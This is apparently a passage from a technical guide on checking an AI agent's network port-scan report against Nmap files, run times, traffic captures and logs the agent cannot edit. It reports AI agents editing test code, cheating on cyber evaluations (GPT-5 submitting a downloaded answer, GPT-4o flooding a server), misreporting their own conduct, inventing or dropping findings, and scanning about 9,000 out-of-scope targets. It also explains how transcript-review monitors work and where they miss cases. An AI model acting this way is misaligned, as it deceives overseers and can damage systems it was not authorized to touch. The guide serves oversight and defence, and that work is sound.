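*The Full DTD* (McVey), the formal definition of the XML format, also allows the file to mark a run as failed, a target as skipped because it was invalid, or a host as timed out. A timeout can explain why an open port is missing from the results. In *Re: XML output incomplete*, Fifield (2020) answered a user whose scan output lacked an open port, although a recording of the packets sent and received showed that port 80 had replied to Nmap. The scan had exceeded the 900-second limit per host that comes with Nmap's fastest timing setting, and Nmap discards everything it has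 found on a host that exceeds its limit. The closing summary still counted the host as up.

The third comparison has to run in both directions. Suppose the raw scan file lists 1,260 open ports and the report contains 1,200. Looking up each reported port in the file reveals any that the agent invented or misread. The checker also has to look up each open port from the file in the report to find the 60 that the agent dropped, because retesting the report's entries cannot reveal missing ones.

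The program can also check service names. The XML file records whether Nmap identified a service by exchanging data with it or only looked up the port number in a table. If the report lists "Apache web server" and the file records only a table lookup for that port, the agent had no evidence for the name.

Strike uses a similar check on a language model that reads its agent's logs. The model has to support each claim with a quotation from the log, and a program searches the log for it. Of 759 claims with quotations, 297 (39 percent) quoted text that was not in the log, and the program discarded them. But in one reading that Strike audited line by line, two of the seven diagnoses were wrong even though all 11 quotations were genuine.

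A port list has the same limitation. The order, the commands, the file and the report can all match and still be wrong about the network, as they would have been for the false hosts in Iran. The checker therefore still needs reference checks on the network itself.

The comparison program can also contain mistakes. One of Strike's programs reported that an agent had left 92 percent of a target's discovered surface unattacked, when the correct figure was 5 percent. The program had ignored everything the agent sent through the browser, the agent's main tool. Before relying on the program, the checker can test it on a copy of the report with one port added, one removed and one moved to another host, and see whether it detects all three changes.

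### Exit codes, run times and packet counts

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero normally means success. The exit code can show that the scanner is missing or crashed, but not that a firewall dropped every probe, because Nmap still finishes normally in that case. The exit code can also come from a different program. If the agent runs `nmap 10.0.15.0/24 | tee scan.txt` to save a copy of the output, many command shells return the exit code of `tee`, which is zero even if Nmap is not installed.

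Run time is a better test of coverage, because a scan's rate limits how many probes it can send in that time. Nmap's `--max-rate` option caps the number of packets it sends per second. At 1,000 probes a second, sending one probe to each of the company's 4,096,000 address-port pairs takes 4,096 seconds, or about 68 minutes. If the scan finished in 20 minutes at that rate, it tested at most 1,200,000 pairs, or 29 percent.

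That does not necessarily mean the scan failed. By default, Nmap first sends up to four probes to each address to see whether a host is there, then scans ports only on hosts that reply. The table shows the minimum times if 1,000 of the 4,096 addresses reply.

| What the command tests | Probes, at least | Minimum time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ports on every address (`-Pn`) | 4,096,000 | 68 minutes |
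| 1,000 ports on the 1,000 hosts that reply | about 1,016,000 | 17 minutes |
| 100 ports on the 1,000 hosts that reply | about 116,000 | 2 minutes |

A 20-minute scan therefore fits the second row. Whether it was complete depends on what the company asked for. If it asked for every pair, the agent should have used `-Pn`, which makes Nmap treat every address as active. A two-minute scan would be too short for either request, so the agent probably tested fewer ports.

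A long run time is much weaker evidence. Nmap's *Timing and Performance* says that a scan can take longer if its timeouts are too short, because Nmap resends probes while the replies are still on their way. Settings can also change the run time a lot. In an account in Nmap's manual, Jack Mogren of the Mayo Clinic describes cutting a scan of 676,352 addresses from nearly a week to 46 hours. A checker who doesn't know the probe rate can't tell much from the duration alone.

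A traffic capture gives the actual rate and the number of packets. If the agent used `-Pn`, the capture should contain at least 4,096,000 probes, and usually many more, because Nmap repeats probes that get no reply. The program should count the distinct address-port pairs in the capture, because five million probes might cover every pair at least once or only 2.5 million pairs twice.

A packet capture on the scanning machine shows which probes left it, and a capture inside the target's block shows which probes arrived. If the 256,000 probes for the sixteenth block appear in the first capture but not in the second, something between the two capture points dropped them.

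### Separating an empty block from a failed scan

Suppose the report lists no open ports in 10.0.15.0/24, the company's sixteenth block. The records can usually explain why.

| What the records contain | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No command that covers the block | The agent never scanned it |
| An error, or a file without a closing summary | The scan failed or stopped early |
| No hosts up | The addresses are unused, or something blocked the first probes |
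| Hosts marked as timed out | Nmap gave up and discarded its results |
| Hosts up, but no replies from any port | A firewall dropped the port probes |
| Hosts up, and resets from closed ports | The scan reached the hosts and found no open ports |

Only the last row supports the statement that the block has no open ports. Even resets are not conclusive, because some firewalls send fake resets for addresses that are unused or off limits.

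The third row is the easiest to misread. *Reporting on hosts which are down in a port scan* (2008), a message to Nmap's development mailing list, shows the output for one address that did not answer the initial ping. The scan ended after 0.427 seconds with "0 hosts up" and no entry for the address. Nmap may format this output differently now, but an agent that searched it for open ports would have found nothing and seen no error.

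Nmap can also report "0 hosts up" when a host is live. *Default host detection* (Wood, 2017) describes a host that answered an ordinary ping while Nmap reported it as down. With host discovery turned off, Nmap found the port open. If a block seems empty, the checker can repeat the scan with `-Pn`, which turns off host discovery. Nmap then assumes that every host is up, so the checker has to look at the replies from the ports instead of the host count.

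A test service planted in each block also makes empty results easier to interpret, provided that every scan command includes the service's port. If the scan file lists only the test service, the scan reached the block. If the test service is missing too, the report should mark that block as "not tested."

### Keeping the records where the agent can't edit them

All these comparisons assume that the records are genuine. An agent that can write to the scan folder can overwrite a file by accident or fill a gap with invented text. Nmap's default type of scan also generally requires administrator rights on Linux and other Unix systems, and an agent with those rights can usually change every log on the same machine.

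The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that five AI models had edited the test code that decided whether they passed one of its programming evaluations. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

The company can follow the same principle by letting the agent submit commands to a small program on another machine instead of giving the agent direct access to Nmap. The program runs Nmap, saves the command, the exit code and the XML file in a folder the agent can't write to, and sends the agent a copy. If the agent's copy differs from the saved one, the company should rely on the saved one. The traffic capture should also run on a separate machine, such as the gateway between the scanner and the target network.

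An agent's own account of what it did cannot replace these records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its cyber tests for cheating, meaning actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI analyzed attempted to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterward, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI used a language model to find these attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

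### How CAISI reviews what agents did

A simple program can show which commands an agent ran, but not always whether the agent did the task acceptably. For example, an agent might copy a list of open ports from an old inventory it found on a server, then run a quick scan only to make the results look real. To notice this, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results.

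CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot-checking transcripts may miss infrequent behavior such as cheating. Hamin and Edelman report how often CAISI found cheating in its own past tests. They count a solution as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how the test worked.

At least 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, contained a solution obtained by cheating. For CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit known vulnerabilities, the figure was at least 4.8 percent. At those rates, a random sample of 30 logs would include at least one such case about 77 percent of the time for CVE-Bench, but only about 9 percent for Cybench. A reviewer would have to read about 1,000 Cybench logs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

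In one Cybench case, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution to the challenge, searched it for the secret string that counts as the answer, and submitted that string. In a CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scoring accepted both results because it checked only the string or the state of the server.

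CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used language models instead:

1. Three models each receive the transcript, the task's score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Each model lists any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
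3. Software combines the three models' scores. CAISI's published figures include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. While developing the tool, CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases the models miss. Telling the models the intended solution made them much more reliable. For a port scan, the equivalent would be giving them the order, the list of forbidden addresses and the raw scan file.

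CAISI acknowledges that its tool can still miss cases, calls such tools relatively "nascent", and expects evaluators to keep combining them with manual inspection. Averaging three models reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, but not of mistakes that all three share, which Hossain and colleagues found to be common among AI judges. The logs came from older tests that used different models and numbers of attempts, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

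### Scans that leave the authorized scope

A port list can be correct even if the agent broke the rules to produce it. Suppose the addresses just above the company's range, starting at 10.0.16.0, belong to factory machines that may crash when scanned. The agent scans 10.0.0.0/19, twice as many addresses as it was told to scan, and leaves the extra hosts out of its report. All 1,200 findings in the report are real and within scope, so every retest succeeds.

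Comparing the order with the commands would catch this mistake if the log contains every command. But an agent can also probe addresses with a script of its own that leaves no scan file, or through another machine it has logged in to. Traffic records are more reliable because they cover packets from any program. The company needs to compare every destination in these records with the order, because a single probe to a forbidden machine can do harm, and a sample of a few thousand packets from a scan with millions would almost certainly miss it.

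Agents have scanned far outside their assignments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test model that could not reach its fictional target and scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet.

Traffic records made at the gateway may miss packets between two machines in the same block, because those packets may not pass through the gateway. The company should therefore also record traffic at the scanning machine's network connection. If the agent can log in to other machines, the company should record their traffic too.

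Recording the traffic reveals a violation only after it has happened. A firewall that lets the scanner reach only the addresses in the order can prevent most violations, if the agent can't change its rules. CAISI similarly restricts its own cyber tests, letting agents install software but reach only specific approved internet domains. The firewall should log the packets it blocks, because an attempt to reach a forbidden address may mean the agent misunderstood the order.
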